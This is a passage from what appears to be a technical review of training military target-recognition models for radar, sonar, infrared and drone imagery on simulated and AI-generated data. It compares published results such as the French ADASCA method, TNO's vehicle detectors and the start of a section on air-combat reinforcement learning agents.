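The same methods did even worse on MSTAR when the team trained them on its own simulated images. The best score was 27 percent without random shifts and 54 percent with them. Training had gone smoothly in every case, so it gave no sign of the failure, as with the two launcher detectors and the concrete pad.

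### Domain randomisation in ADASCA

The French team's method, which it later named ADASCA, combines two techniques. The first, domain randomisation, varies a simulation's settings widely, even unrealistically, so that the model does not depend on any one of them. Robotics researchers developed it to train robots in simulation for use in the real world. It works because a network learns whatever lowers its penalty during training. If every simulated tank stood on equally dark ground, the network could use the contrast to recognise tanks. Varying the ground's brightness randomly, regardless of vehicle type, means that relying on it no longer lowers the penalty.

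Camus and colleagues downloaded a 3D model of each of the ten MSTAR vehicles and gave the surfaces generic materials. They expected many of the details to be wrong, and many were. The lorry model was 40 centimetres too long and had no front winch. A part at the back of the BTR-60 model sat too high and created bright reflections that the real vehicle did not have. They also treated a wooden log on the anti-aircraft gun as metal. Models from the internet suited the experiment because an army might have nothing better, but somebody could also tamper with them.

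Before each pass through the training set, the software altered every image separately. It chose a random resolution between about 0.2 and 0.35 metres and a random background brightness, with the brightest possible background reflecting about 30 times as much power as the darkest. It also varied the background's texture, the radar's electronic noise and the vehicle's position. Finally, it deleted a random half of the vehicle's brightest points so that the network could not rely on a single hatch or fuel barrel.

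The second technique is adversarial training. It uses the faint patterns that researchers compute in laboratory evasion attacks, but with the aim of making the model sturdier. For a training image x, the software calculates g, the direction in which a small change to the pixels would raise the network's penalty fastest. It then trains the network on

x′ = x + ε × g / ‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the length of g and ε sets the strength of the change. The network has to learn features that survive this disturbance.

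With both techniques, accuracy on MSTAR's measured images averaged 75.3 percent. The team then removed the parts of its method one after another to see how much each contributed.

| Removed, in this order | Accuracy on MSTAR |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.3 percent |
| Averaging over shifted copies of each test image | 74.2 percent |
| Averaging over ten networks | 73.4 percent |
| The larger network, replaced by a smaller one | 66.7 percent |
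| Adversarial training | 50.5 percent |
| Domain randomisation | 43.1 or 25.5 percent |
| Random shifts of the vehicle | 23.5 or 19.3 percent |

The last two rows have two figures each because, without randomisation, the team had to choose one brightness for the background. The higher figure comes from a setting close to MSTAR's real ground and the lower from the worst setting the team tried. Randomisation therefore added 7 points when the developer guessed the ground correctly and 25 when the guess was bad. An army usually cannot know the ground in advance, so the larger benefit may be closer to what it would see. The contribution of each part would differ somewhat if the team had removed the parts in another order.

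In a smaller comparison with five classes, increasing the number of simulated images from 386 to 2,215 also raised accuracy, from 64 to 79 percent.

### Two simulators and the same 3D models

Researchers had long disagreed about which simplifications a radar simulator can make without spoiling the training data. Comparing published scores couldn't settle this, because each team used its own simulator, 3D models and network. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) changed only the simulator.

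MOCEM, which Scalian has developed for the French defence ministry for more than twenty years, searches the 3D model for the plates, dihedrals, trihedrals and rough surfaces that dominate a radar image, then calculates each one's echo with a ready-made equation. Because it examines the geometry exactly, it does not miss small parts. But it ignores reflections that fit none of its categories, and in this experiment it followed at most three bounces.

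Scalian's newer program, Salsa, is a ray tracer that sends a dense bundle of rays at the vehicle, follows each through up to five bounces, and adds up the returns. It does not need a list of shapes, because the bright points emerge from the sum, but it can miss details that fall between the rays. The two programs share much of their physics, since both treat radar waves as straight rays until the last surface and calculate the returning wave there.

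For both simulators, the team used ten downloaded models with generic materials. It produced an image of each model at every half degree of azimuth and at depression angles of 16, 17 and 18 degrees, for a total of 21,600 images per simulator. The team trained networks with ADASCA and tested them on MSTAR's 3,203 measured images taken at a depression angle of 15 degrees, including the additional versions of the T-72 and BMP-2.

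Accuracy was 80.58 percent after training on MOCEM images, 86.35 percent after training on Salsa images, and 87.91 percent after training on both. The gap between the two simulators is about 185 test images, which is a lot for programs that share so much physics. A developer who had only MOCEM might have concluded that training on simulated images could reach no more than about 81 percent.

The gain from combining the two is less certain. It was 1.6 points, or about 50 images, and the team published no range over repeated runs. In the 2022 study, scores from averaging different sets of networks trained in the same way ranged from 74.4 to 76.2 percent, a wider spread than this gain. The team attributes the gain to each simulator making up for some of the other's errors. That is plausible, but chance or the greater variety of images could account for some of the gain.

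The model correctly named 99 percent of the bulldozers and about 90 percent or more of five other classes. It did worst on the T-72, at 76.1 percent, and labelled 20.4 percent of T-72 images as T-62s, which are similar in size and shape. If all main battle tanks count as one class, overall accuracy is 92.14 percent. That figure would suit an officer who only needs to find tanks, but not an analyst who uses the type of tank to identify which unit has arrived.

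Recognition of the T-72 also hardly benefited from three years of work. In 2022 the team's models correctly identified 77 percent of T-72s and 48 percent of BRDM-2 scout cars. By 2025 accuracy had risen to around 90 percent for the BRDM-2 but fallen by one percentage point for the T-72. MSTAR has three versions of the T-72 and the simulation had only one, which may be limiting accuracy. However, MSTAR also has three versions of the BMP-2, and recognition of that vehicle improved.

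A possible weakness of the whole series is that its developers have tested on the same 3,203 images since 2022 and kept the variations that scored better, such as a simpler way of computing the adversarial changes. Such choices can gradually fit a method to its test. Camus and colleagues therefore report a repetition in which the people who simulated the images and trained the models never saw the test data. It used different vehicles, a different radar and different viewing angles, and the results were "similar". This is better evidence of transfer than a slightly higher score on MSTAR would be. But the repetition is covered in one sentence, without an accuracy, a number of classes or a description of the ground, so outsiders can't judge how similar the results were. The company also developed both simulators, which makes an independent repetition more desirable.

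### The ground beneath the vehicle

The follow-up by Camus and colleagues examined the bounce between vehicle and ground. It was possible because Salsa had become fast. In 2022 the team's two computers had needed two weeks to simulate a training set with MOCEM. With somewhat coarser rays, Salsa produced 21,600 images in about seven minutes on one graphics card, with no loss of accuracy. (There was a limit to this. When each ray stood for a patch about 30 centimetres wide, accuracy collapsed to 42 percent.)

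The team simulated the same vehicles without bounce from the ground, then on a flat surface, and then on nine rough surfaces, ranging from one similar to tarmac to extremely rugged earth. It trained separate models on each set and tested them on MSTAR. The models trained without ground bounce scored 77.9 percent, and those trained on flat ground scored 79.4. Those trained on rough surfaces scored between 82.3 and 86.4 percent, with the best result from moderately rough bare soil. Soil moisture made little difference.

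A wrong guess about roughness could thus lower the score by more than 4 points, and leaving out the bounce lowered it by 8.5. The team knew which soil was best only because it could check the results against measured images. It also believes that all the MSTAR vehicles stood on the same field, so one simulated surface may happen to suit the whole test, whereas in a war the ground changes from one image to the next.

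To prepare for that, the team picked one of the nine surfaces at random each time an image entered training. Models trained this way averaged 86.5 percent on MSTAR, which matches the best single surface without needing to know which one it is. Averaging five models gave 87 percent, close to the score from combining two simulators. Because this result used only Salsa, it supports the idea that variety in general accounts for part of the earlier gain.

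The ground hardly varies in MSTAR, so it can't be used to test whether these models handle different surfaces. The team tested this on new simulated images, altered with adversarial patterns to stand in for the reality gap. Models trained on one surface lost an average of 3.7 points of accuracy when tested on another. Models trained on all nine averaged 93.6 percent and stayed above 91 percent on every surface. The loss is probably real, since it is similar in size to the MSTAR result. The 93.6 percent is weak evidence of performance on real radar, because the training and test images came from the same simulator and the same 3D models. The simulated surfaces also had only random bumps, with no trees, walls or ditches.

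### Comparison with models trained on measured data

Models trained on measured images have an easier task on MSTAR than models trained on simulated images, so their scores of 99 and 88 percent are not directly comparable. MSTAR's training and test images show the same individual vehicles with the same equipment in the same places, and differ by only two degrees in depression angle.

Networks trained on MSTAR identify vehicles partly from the ground around them. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a modern network on the dataset and reached 99.1 percent accuracy. When he blanked out the middle of every training and test image, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, accuracy was still 73.3 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Researchers have known of this flaw for two decades, and Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering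 and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, traced it to ground textures that correlate with the type of vehicle. A network trained only on the vehicles scored 98.5 percent in Shaya's experiments, so the background isn't necessary, but networks trained in the ordinary way still use it. Shaya cites an earlier study in which removing the background from the test images cut a trained network's accuracy from 98 to 33 percent.

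A model trained with ADASCA can't use this shortcut, because its simulated backgrounds are random and unrelated to the type of vehicle. Its 88 percent score has to come from the vehicle and its shadow, which makes the score more informative than its size suggests.

In 2022, Camus and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by training a network on measured images of only one version of the T-72 and one of the BMP-2, along with the eight other classes. The network was right 93 percent of the time on the same version of the T-72, but only 72 percent on other versions. For the BMP-2, accuracy fell from 80 to 68 percent. The team's simulation-trained models averaged 77 percent on the T-72 and 80 percent on the BMP-2, better than the network trained on measured images did on the other versions.

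This doesn't yet establish that simulated images are as good as measured ones. The comparison covers only two classes, as the team acknowledges. The measured images were also used to train an older, simpler network, without randomisation or adversarial training, so part of the advantage may come from the method rather than the simulated data. Training the same network in the same way on both kinds of data would separate the two effects.

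Camus and colleagues suggest using measured images to adjust the simulator and validate the model instead of for training. Simulation can't replace measured images in that role. The team knows that its model is right 88 percent of the time because it could test the model on 3,203 labelled images of real vehicles. An army could simulate a training set within minutes for a new launcher that no friendly radar has recorded, but it would have no comparable way to measure the resulting model's accuracy.

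### New scenes and steeper views

MSTAR's vehicles stand in open grass. The newer ATRNet-STAR dataset, from China's National University of Defense Technology, has 40 civilian vehicles in five settings: a city, a factory, woodland, sandy ground and bare soil. It contains about 97,000 distinct images, each in two versions. Drones recorded the images at depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees, with a resolution of 12 to 15 centimetres, compared with 30 centimetres for MSTAR.

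The best network tested by Liu and colleagues scored 96 percent when training and test images came from the same mixture of conditions. When they trained ten networks on the two open settings and tested them on the city, factory and woodland, the scores fell to between 13 and 34 percent. Training at 15 degrees and testing at the steeper angles gave 22 to 43 percent. All of these networks were trained on measured rather than simulated images, so the lower scores come entirely from dataset shift.

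Shaya tested how much of the drop in performance between scenes is due to the background. His network scored 97 percent in the scenes used in training and 23 percent in new ones. It scored 31 percent in the new scenes when everything outside a square around the vehicle was blanked out, so removing most of the background recovered only 8 of the 74 lost points. Much of the rest may come from changes to the vehicle's echoes. Liu and colleagues show that buildings can block the radar's view and that nearby trees can add their reflections to the vehicle's. Random backgrounds, like those in ADASCA, address only the effect of the background, which is the smaller part of the problem.

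Simulation is more useful for covering viewing angles. With a fixed number of measured images, Shaya found an average accuracy of 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. A simulator can easily fill such gaps because it can draw the vehicle from any direction. But the MSTAR results don't show how well those extra views would transfer, because the French training images lay within three degrees of the test angle.

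### Vehicles outside the list

Every image in the French test shows one of the ten vehicles in the training set. A network of this kind has no other answer to give. It computes a total z for each class and turns the ten totals into scores:

score for class k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_10))

The scores always add up to 1. If the model computes a total of 5 for "T-72" and 1 for each other class from an image of a crane lorry, it gives the lorry a score of 0.86 as a T-72.

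Precision then falls when vehicles from the ten classes are rare, as it did on the Chinese coast. If only 100 of 1,000 passing vehicles belong to those classes and nothing screens out the rest, a model with 88 percent accuracy correctly names only 88 of the 1,000. The test also doesn't measure whether the model can find vehicles in a wide scene, because each image is already cropped to place one vehicle near the middle.

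Developers can add a step that rejects unfamiliar objects, and some evidence suggests that this works for models trained on simulated images. Inkawhich and colleagues report that their models were nearly 10 percent better than baseline methods at picking out real vehicles missing from the training set. Their test also used SAMPLE vehicles, with all the advantages of that dataset. Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio have since added the rest of the public MSTAR images to SAMPLE (*SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR*), partly so that researchers can test models on vehicles they ought to reject.

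Decoys are a harder case because an enemy builds them to resemble a particular target. The French test on MSTAR includes no decoys. The closest check in the group's published work is in *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024), which covers a separate program that finds targets in a scene. The researchers pasted a simulated tree and a simulated country house into MSTAR backgrounds to learn whether the program reacted to anything artificial. A dummy tank with metal corners in the right places would be a much harder test.

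A related error can occur when a training set shows some vehicles from more angles than others. Shaya trained networks on images of 40 vehicles seen from 15 degrees, adding images from 60 degrees for only 30 of them. He then tested the networks on images of the other ten from 60 degrees. They identified 9 percent of these images correctly, compared with 22 percent when the training set had no images from 60 degrees, and assigned 89.5 percent to one of the 30 vehicles. He attributes this to the networks having learned to treat a steep view as evidence for those 30. He calls such errors confident, but his published results give the labels without the confidence scores.

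Something similar could happen to an army that has measured radar images of its own vehicles but only simulated images of the enemy's. A network trained on that mixture might learn to treat the texture of measured images as a sign that a vehicle is friendly. Every image in the field has that texture, so the network could label enemy tanks as friendly. None of these studies tested for this. Training on simulated images of both sides' vehicles would avoid it.

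## How much real data vehicle and sonar models still need

Mixing measured and simulated images could create a shortcut of that kind, but with ordinary photographs it has also greatly improved accuracy. Much of the evidence comes from TNO, the Dutch institute for applied scientific research. In its most striking result, adding two real photographs of each vehicle type raised a detector's score by about two-thirds. But those photographs came from the same internet search as the test images, and later experiments show how much accuracy such detectors lose when the vehicles' appearance or the camera position changes.

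### Two photographs of each vehicle type

In *Combining simulated data, foundation models, and few real samples*, Heslinga, Eker and colleagues (2024) trained detectors to tell 15 vehicle types apart. Eleven are Western, such as the Leopard tank and the Boxer troop carrier. The other four are Soviet or Russian: the T-90 tank, the BTR-80 carrier, the BRDM-2 scout car and the 2S19 howitzer. The team placed 3D models of the vehicles inside 360-degree background photographs and rendered 800 pictures of each type, or 12,000 in all. It also collected 959 real photographs from the internet and set aside 449 for testing and 150 for validation (checking progress during training), which left 24 per type to train on.

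The team compared two detectors. Mask R-CNN had already been trained on a public collection of everyday photographs, and Grounding DINO, a newer model that links pictures with text, on much larger collections. The scores are mAP, which TNO averages over several overlap thresholds, most of them above 50%.

| Training images per vehicle type | Mask R-CNN | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|
| 800 simulated | 0.338 | 0.337 |
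| 2 real | 0.272 | 0.237 |
| 800 simulated and 2 real | 0.559 | 0.529 |
| 8 real | 0.554 | 0.640 |
| 800 simulated and 8 real | 0.691 | 0.802 |
| 24 real | 0.722 | 0.856 |
| 800 simulated and 24 real | 0.762 | 0.901 |

Simulation alone did badly mainly because many of the vehicles look alike. An earlier TNO detector, also trained only on simulated pictures, had scored 0.76 on four types that are easy to tell apart. The later test used 15 types, including several tanks and several troop carriers, and small errors in the 3D models may hide the details that distinguish them. Adding two photographs per type to the simulated pictures helped a great deal, but the result was still far from dependable. Mask R-CNN recognised 26 percent of the Leopards with this mix, compared with 3 percent when trained on the photographs alone.

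The table also shows roughly how many photographs the simulated data can replace. With Mask R-CNN, 12,000 rendered pictures plus two photographs per type scored about the same as eight photographs per type, so the rendered pictures replaced about 90 photographs. With Grounding DINO they replaced fewer, since eight photographs per type scored 0.11 higher than the mixture. For a vehicle with many pictures online, finding 90 more photographs is probably a better use of a developer's time. Simulation is more useful for a vehicle that nobody has photographed, but the relevant score there is 0.34. Even that score depends partly on real images, because both detectors had learned from everyday photographs before TNO trained them.

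Why so few photographs help so much is still an open question, according to *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review by TNO and the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The photographs may stop detectors from relying on shortcuts such as over-clean rendered edges, which don't help with real pictures. The review also cites evidence that detectors trained on real and on synthetic images differ mainly in their later layers, which combine simple features such as edges into whole objects. A few photographs might be enough to correct those combinations, whereas relearning the simple features would take far more.

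### Removing one kind of variation at a time

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose whether to make simulated pictures more varied or more realistic. Eker, Heslinga and colleagues (2023) tested the value of variety by removing it in *The effect of simulation variety*. They used four dissimilar vehicles: a scout car, a troop carrier, a howitzer and a lorry. Heslinga, Fokkinga and colleagues summarise the results in *On the use of simulated data for target recognition and mission planning*.

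The full simulation had 100 backgrounds, camera distances from 10 to 100 metres, vehicles facing in every direction and tilted as if on uneven ground, several subtypes of each vehicle, and three or four surface textures. In each experiment the team reduced one of these and left the rest unchanged, using only four backgrounds, for example, or three distances, four headings or a single texture. In another, it rendered 100 pictures per type instead of 800. Every reduction lowered the score on real photographs.

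Every kind of variety was therefore needed, but the tests can't be used to rank them, because cutting backgrounds from 100 to four is a much larger reduction than cutting textures from three to one. The result for subtypes is also uncertain. It changed considerably depending on which subtype the team kept, probably because the 3D models differed in quality.

For the 15-type task, the team made nearly all the cuts to variety at once while keeping 800 pictures per type, and Mask R-CNN's score fell from 0.338 to 0.192. Variety also helped when the models were trained with real photographs. When Mask R-CNN had 24 photographs per type, adding the monotonous pictures left its score at 0.72, while adding the varied ones raised it to 0.76. Grounding DINO gained a little from the monotonous pictures and more from the varied ones.

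These experiments support variety, but they provide little evidence against realism, because it stayed the same throughout. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that in several studies more variation improved the transfer to real images more than better visual realism did. TNO's evidence, however, suggests that realism matters. In *Balancing 3D-model fidelity for training a vehicle detector on simulated data*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2024) noticed that accuracy reached 85 percent for some vehicles, while the detector never identified others correctly. The vehicles it identified well tended to have more detailed 3D models. The T-90 model had 12,261 polygons, the flat faces that make up its surface, and the M109 howitzer model had 625.

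The team then simplified the models to about 1,000 polygons each, which turned the T-90's smoke-grenade launchers into a plain block. This lowered Mask R-CNN's score from 0.349 to between 0.286 and 0.318, depending on the method. Detail therefore mattered, but it doesn't fully explain the failures. When the team simplified only the detailed models, accuracy rose for some of the crude ones, which it had left unchanged. The detector had apparently been predicting the well-modelled vehicles too often. A developer who improves only the model of the most important target could create the same bias, causing the detector to report that target where it isn't.

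### The same object in two sonar representations

In TNO's sonar experiment, the same simulated objects transferred well or badly depending on how the team presented the echoes to the network. This is a good reason to doubt the assumption behind the argument over realism, that a simulation is realistic to some overall degree.

The task was to find unexploded bombs on and under the seabed in places such as harbours. TNO's sonar combines echoes along its path into an image, much as synthetic aperture radar does. The team used two aluminium cylinders as stand-ins for bombs, one a metre long and filled with water, the other 60 centimetres long and solid. It simulated how sound would make each cylinder vibrate and produced more than 1,000 echoes, varying the angle, burial depth and sediment type. It inserted these echoes into real recordings of the seabed and trained a network to separate them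 from about 500 pieces of real clutter. It then tested the network on 87 measured recordings of the cylinders and 153 of other clutter.

One version of the network received sonar images, which show where the echoes came from. The other received multi-aspect acoustic colour, which plots how strongly an object echoes at each frequency from each angle. A metal cylinder rings when sound hits it, at frequencies that depend on its size and contents, so acoustic colour can give clues about an object's composition that are hard to get from an image.

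With sonar images, the network did nearly as well on the measured cylinders as on simulated ones, but with acoustic colour it did substantially worse on the measured ones. Heslinga and colleagues found that the images had less noise relative to the signal, which may account for part of the difference. Another likely reason is that a simulation easily gets a cylinder's length and outline right, whereas the way the cylinder rings depends on details such as its internal structure and the surrounding sediment.

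A little algebra shows why the features a model uses are so important. If φ₁ to φₙ measure how strongly each feature appears in an input, and w₁ to wₙ are the weights that a simple detector gives them, the total behind its score is

z = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Let dᵢ be the difference between the average strength of feature i in measured targets and in simulated ones. The average total then changes by

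w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

when the model moves from simulated to measured targets. A badly simulated feature does no harm if its weight is close to zero, while a small error in a heavily weighted feature can change the answer. The reality gap therefore belongs to the simulator and the model together, and a developer can't measure it by comparing pictures alone. TNO's choice of network for the vehicle detectors followed similar reasoning. Ruis, Liezenga and colleagues (2024) had found that transformers, a newer type of network, suit simulated training data because they rely more on shape and less on texture than older designs.

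The representation that transfers best can leave out useful information. A network that uses only outlines might confuse a bomb with a piece of pipe of the same size, even if the ringing could have distinguished them. The experiment did not test this, and it covered only two man-made objects.

### Editing the simulation to change what the model uses

A developer can edit simulated images to change the weights a model learns from them. Mital, Malzard and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London did this with the US Army Research Laboratory in *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024). They used night-time infrared video of eight vehicles. They trained a small detector on 9,000 real images showing the vehicles roughly from the front and back, then tested it on side views. Its mean average precision (mAP) was 0.900 at an overlap threshold of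 0.5. Adding 9,000 simulated images that included side views raised the mAP to 0.946.

The extra images also made some confusions more common, so the team used SHAP to look for the causes. SHAP hides random parts of an image about a thousand times and records how the detector's score changes, which gives an estimate of how much each part contributed. When the detector mistook a civilian off-road car for a BTR-70 troop carrier, it relied on the car's warm bonnet, which looked like the carrier's hot exhaust. It relied more on the rear of the car when it identified the car correctly.

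The team removed false reflections from the simulated car's bodywork so that the useful parts looked more like those of the real car. The detector then confused the car with the BTR-70 24 times, down from 57, and the mAP rose to 0.957. The detector also confused an anti-aircraft gun with the BTR-70. The team made the simulated gun less realistic, with a much darker hot engine panel than on the real vehicle, to discourage the network from relying on that panel. This edit also raised the mAP to 0.957, and the two edits together raised it to 0.961.

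A realistic edit and an unrealistic one were thus equally useful, which suggests that realism and variety can both help produce the right weights. The effect of an edit is hard to predict, however. A network trained on guns with dark engines could have learned to classify any vehicle with a bright spot as a BTR-70, which would have made the confusion worse. The team found out by running SHAP on real side views, which the detector had supposedly never seen. An army without such images could still edit its simulation, but would not know which mistakes to correct.

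### Images from generative models

Building and editing 3D models takes time and skill, so developers have tried to replace them with image generators. Felter, Sustaita and Starling compared the two methods at the US Military Academy at West Point in *Synthetic Data for Target Acquisition* (2024). They gathered drone-style photographs of tanks, mostly from the war in Ukraine, and used 508 for training and 183 for testing. They produced 1,254 synthetic images with Unreal Engine, a video-game program, and 810 with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator. The detector had to find tanks but not identify their type.

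Adding either kind of synthetic image to the photographs improved the results by roughly 10 percent. The mAP on the test photographs was 0.719 with Unreal Engine and 0.700 with Stable Diffusion, a difference too small to establish which is better. Stable Diffusion did better in most comparisons on a second set of 193 photographs. The team also had fewer Stable Diffusion images, and some showed tanks without a main gun. The team kept these because removing every flawed image would have left too few.

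The order of training mattered more than the source of the images. Mixing real and synthetic images worked best, and training on synthetic images before real ones came close. Training on synthetic images after real ones brought no significant improvement, probably because the network finished by adapting to synthetic tanks. Networks trained only on synthetic images did poorly.

TNO later tried a stronger image generator on its 15 vehicle types. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) adapted the diffusion model FLUX to each type, using the same 8 or 24 photographs they gave the detector. They then generated 150 new pictures per type. The scores are mean average precision (mAP) at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

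| Training images | With 8 photographs per type | With 24 photographs per type |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 0.629 | 0.831 |
| FLUX images only | 0.488 | 0.577 |
| Photographs and FLUX images | 0.709 | 0.859 |
| Photographs and 3D simulation | 0.778 | 0.879 |
| All three | 0.791 | 0.884 |

The 3D simulation alone scored 0.266. FLUX scored much higher, but each of its images drew on real photographs of the vehicle, so its score doesn't show how well a model can do without them. The generated images were worse training material than the few photographs behind them, but they helped when combined with them, presumably because FLUX could introduce dust, weather and new backgrounds. The 3D models helped more, probably because they contained the vehicle's shape from every side. FLUX often ignored instructions about the viewpoint and drew vehicles from the front. When the team forced it to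 follow outlines taken from the 3D models, the score for all three sources combined, with eight photographs, rose from 0.791 to 0.827.

*Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) cites a non-military study that compared classifiers trained on Stable Diffusion images with classifiers trained on relevant real pictures from the generator's own training collection. The classifiers trained on real pictures consistently performed better.

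### When more synthetic data lowers the score

In the TNO results, synthetic images help less as the number of photographs grows. In an experiment by the Danish defence software company Systematic, they made the detector worse once there were enough real images. Berndt's *Teaching AI to Spot Vehicles When Real Data Is Scarce* describes training the detector of lorries, tanks and air-defence systems on up to 420 real images, with and without 420 rendered ones, and testing it on 320 others.

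Adding the rendered images to 21 real ones raised the F1 score from 32 to 57 percent and doubled recall. With 42 real images, F1 rose from 35 to 53 percent. With all 420, however, F1 fell from 76 to 65 percent. Precision rose to 97 percent, but the detector found only 48 percent of the vehicles.

Part of this loss may come from calibration. F1 depends on the confidence threshold above which the detector reports a detection, and a model with very high precision and low recall may just be giving lower confidence scores than before. Lowering the threshold could then recover some of the missed vehicles. mAP, which covers many thresholds, would help show whether the detector had really become worse, but Berndt reports only precision, recall and F1.

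The result also doesn't show that synthetic images become harmful above some number of real ones. They still improved the West Point detector, which had 508 photographs of a single class, and TNO's, which had 360 photographs spread over 15 types. TNO had far fewer photographs of each type, and it put great effort into varying its simulation. It is safer to conclude that developers should also train a version without the synthetic images and compare the two, which requires enough real images for a test.

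### Whose photographs, and from where

In TNO's experiments, a few real photographs improved the model considerably, but they came from the same source as the test photographs. The experiments therefore don't show whether an army would gain as much from photographs taken elsewhere. Both sets probably contain the kind of picture photographers like to publish, with a whole vehicle in good light. Some of the gain may come from the model learning what such pictures look like rather than what the vehicle looks like, and the experiments can't separate the two effects.

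Fokkinga and colleagues acknowledge that most of the photographs are close-ups, which makes the vehicles easy to find. They also suggest that the test suited FLUX because it tends to draw vehicles from the front and at close range. Vehicles look much smaller from a drone. If a frame 1,920 pixels wide covers 500 metres of ground, a seven-metre tank is about 27 pixels long, and the barrel and wheels that distinguish one type from another may cover only a pixel or two. The West Point detector, tested on drone-style pictures, reached only 0.72 on the single class "tank" after training on hundreds of photographs. By the same measure, TNO's Mask R-CNN scored 0.89 on 15 types with 24 photographs of each. The detectors and test sets differ too much for a strict comparison, but one would expect a lower score on drone-style pictures.

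Infrared video gives clearer evidence of how the camera's position affects detection. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained a detector on three public drone datasets containing about 24,700 pairs of colour and infrared images in total, most taken from 80 metres or higher. The detector only had to find vehicles, not identify their type. Its mAP was 0.633 on test images from the same datasets, 0.508 on a new dataset with a similar view, and 0.256 on another new dataset filmed from 5 to 20 metres up. The training images were real and numbered in the thousands, but most were taken from much higher up than that. Adding real infrared images from the two new datasets raised the scores on them to 0.675 and 0.523 respectively.

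Enemy vehicles can also change in appearance after they are photographed. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained Grounding DINO on TNO's 360 photographs and tested it on vehicles under branches, nets or multi-spectral camouflage, which hides a vehicle from infrared and other sensors as well as from the eye. The mAP fell from 0.866 on uncovered vehicles of seven types to 0.568 on camouflaged ones. The test images were again close-ups in which a person could easily see the vehicle, and the detector mainly had difficulty identifying its type.

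The team tried to fix this by using a generative model called Qwen to add camouflage to its training photographs, which raised the score to 0.699. It also tried drawing plain black bars across the original photographs. The bars look nothing like camouflage but still raised the score to 0.626. So a little under half of the gain came from hiding parts of the vehicle, and the rest apparently required images that looked realistic. Because both methods started from the same photographs, this is some of the best evidence on how much variety matters compared with realism.

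Qwen's edits helped with branches and nets, which are common in ordinary pictures. For multi-spectral camouflage, which Qwen was evidently less able to depict, the edits lowered the average score from 0.754 to 0.709, although results varied widely between runs. The team then adapted Qwen with 14 real pictures of such camouflage, and the score rose to 0.765. A larger share of edited images raised it to 0.798, but performance on camouflage as a whole declined. The improvement again depended on a few real images, which this time had to show the enemy's new camouflage.

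TNO's mixtures had the same number of real training photographs for every vehicle type, so they can't show whether a detector trained on real photographs of only friendly vehicles would treat a real-looking image as a sign that a vehicle is friendly. However, one result suggests it could. Heslinga and colleagues plotted the features that their Mask R-CNN computed after training on both simulated and real pictures, and the two kinds still formed clearly separate groups, even though the detector worked well.

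TNO also used real photographs beyond those counted for training. In the FLUX experiments, the team used 150 validation photographs, ten per type, to pick the best version of each detector, and another 21 to 50 per type for testing. A developer with only eight photographs of a launcher would have to hold some back from training to pick a version, or pick one without validation photographs.

### When no real image of the target exists

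Real images of a target's surroundings can help even when there are no photographs of the target itself. In the infrared study, Eker and colleagues assumed they had colour pictures from the new locations but no infrared ones. Turning the colour pictures grey and adding them to the training data raised the score from 0.508 to 0.593 on the dataset with the familiar view, and from 0.256 to 0.337 on the low-flying one. Translating them into artificial infrared with a version of Stable Diffusion gave scores of 0.600 and 0.373. Using the grey and translated pictures together raised the scores to 0.624 and about 0.40, more than half of the gain from real infrared images in both cases.

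Some of the remaining gap may be impossible to close this way, because a colour picture doesn't show heat. A lorry that has just arrived can look the same in it as one that has stood cold all night. Translation also introduced errors. One generator, an adapted version of FLUX, sometimes moved vehicles slightly without moving their labels, so the developers' own tool contaminated the training data. Adding its images lowered both scores by 0.045, to below what the detector had achieved without any data from the new locations.

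TNO tried a related approach for long-range sonar, where the water alters an echo. The team simulated air-filled steel spheres as targets and granite spheres as clutter, in four environments with different depths and sound-speed profiles. Classifiers did worst in an environment that was missing from their training, and improved after the team trained them on simulated objects placed in that environment. The method is practical because a navy can usually measure the local water even if it has no recording of the enemy's submarine. The result shows that local conditions matter, but it doesn't show how well the method works at sea, because the test echoes were also simulated.

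For ordinary images, an army can also settle for detecting a military vehicle without identifying its type. A general model can often do this without any training on that type. Fokkinga and colleagues had Grounding DINO draw boxes around the vehicles in their generated pictures, using only the prompt "military vehicle", and judged the boxes accurate on inspection. Such detection may be enough to direct an analyst's attention, at least at close range, but it does not distinguish a missile launcher from a recovery vehicle on the same chassis.

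Measuring how well the resulting model works is harder still. Fokkinga (2024) explores testing with simulated images instead of real ones, partly because live exercises are expensive and can't cover every condition. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite evidence that simulated tests can reproduce many trends from real ones, such as which conditions make a detector worse, but add that such conclusions are only as good as the simulation. If nobody has photographed a launcher, developers would have to guess its shape and use that guess in both the training and test images, so the detector could pass the test even if the guess was wrong.

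## Air combat and planning agents trained in simulators

An air combat simulator has to model the enemy's decisions as well as the enemy's aircraft, and developers have to guess many of those decisions too. Software trained in such simulators has flown real fighter jets since December 2022. These flights are good evidence that skill at handling an aircraft carries over from simulation, but much weaker evidence that combat skill does, because in most of them the opponent was either simulated or transmitting its own position.

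### Learning by trial and error

An air combat agent usually learns by reinforcement learning rather than from labelled examples: it tries actions in a simulator, receives a number called a reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe such an agent, which Lockheed Martin built to fly a simulated F-16. Fifty times per simulated second, it received the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft and set the throttle and control surfaces. Training looked for the behaviour that made this sum as large as possible on average, with a bonus for varied actions so that the agent kept exploring:

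G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

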